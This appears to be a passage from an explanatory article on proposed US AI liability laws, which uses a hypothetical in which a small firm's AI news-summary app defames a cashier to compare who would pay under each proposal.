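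The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and House Republican Celeste Maloy. The sponsors released an outline on November 19 (the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), followed by a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That is nearly the opposite of the White House's idea. The wording fits an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer better than a chatbot that gets a name wrong, and lawmakers may not have had libel in mind.

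Representative Lori Trahan has also drafted a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In October, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described it as draft legislation.

Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law rules out the argument that Air Canada tried about its chatbot, but it creates no new liability. Many state legislatures are also considering safety rules for chatbots, and NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to word them to exempt some of their main products.

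### Who pays when a small firm's app defames someone?

Suppose a three-person firm sells an app that summarizes local news, using a model rented from a large provider. A newspaper reports that a cashier discovered a theft from the till and called the police. The app sends its subscribers a summary with the false claim that the police arrested her for the theft. Her employer fires her, and a court puts her loss at $90,000. The firm has $30,000 and no insurance.

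Under present law, Section 230 probably protects neither company, because the accusation was not in the article. The cashier still has to prove fault. She has a good case against the firm if it never compared its summaries with their sources. The provider supplied a general model, warned that it makes mistakes and did not know about the article, so it could defend itself much as OpenAI did in *Walters*. If that defense succeeded, she would recover $30,000 from the firm and bear the other $60,000 herself. If the provider was careless too, some states would let her collect the whole $90,000 from it. The provider might then demand the money from the firm, if their contract allows it.

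The proposals would change that result as follows.

| Proposal | Status, early December 2026 | Who pays the cashier |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt neutrality rule | Researchers' sample bill | Same as now |
| White House shield, read broadly | Recommendation, not enacted | The firm alone, even if the provider was careless |
| White House shield, read narrowly | Recommendation, not enacted | Same as now |
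| Hawley–Blumenthal exclusion from Section 230 | Blocked in the Senate in 2023, not enacted | Same as now |
| Blackburn draft | Discussion draft | The firm and the provider may share the cost |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The provider, if a false summary counts as an unintended action |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | Possibly the provider, since suing it would be easier |

The broad reading of the White House shield depends on treating the libel as the firm's conduct because the firm published it. The cashier would reply that the provider's model wrote the false sentence. The same disagreement arose in *Bouck*, and a statute that left "third party" undefined would leave it to the courts again.

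The Constitution could limit liability under the SAFE AI Act. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, and a developer would argue that Congress may not either. If courts agreed, a developer that had taken reasonable care might avoid liability even if the statute imposed it.

The exclusion from Section 230 would matter if the newspaper had wrongly reported the arrest and the app had summarized the report faithfully. At present, both companies could argue that the newspaper provided the accusation, and they could keep that defense even after the cashier complained. The exclusion would remove that defense, and a firm that kept showing the summary after she proved it false would face a serious risk of liability.

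None of these rules gives the firm more money. Keller cites average total spending of $55,000 a month for an early-stage startup, so even a successful defense could put a company of this size out of business. Carson proposes compulsory insurance, priced according to a system's capabilities and risk, which would address the missing $60,000 more directly than a shield or a new right to sue. Insurers would need some years of claims to price it well, and the premium would be a noticeable expense for a firm with three employees.
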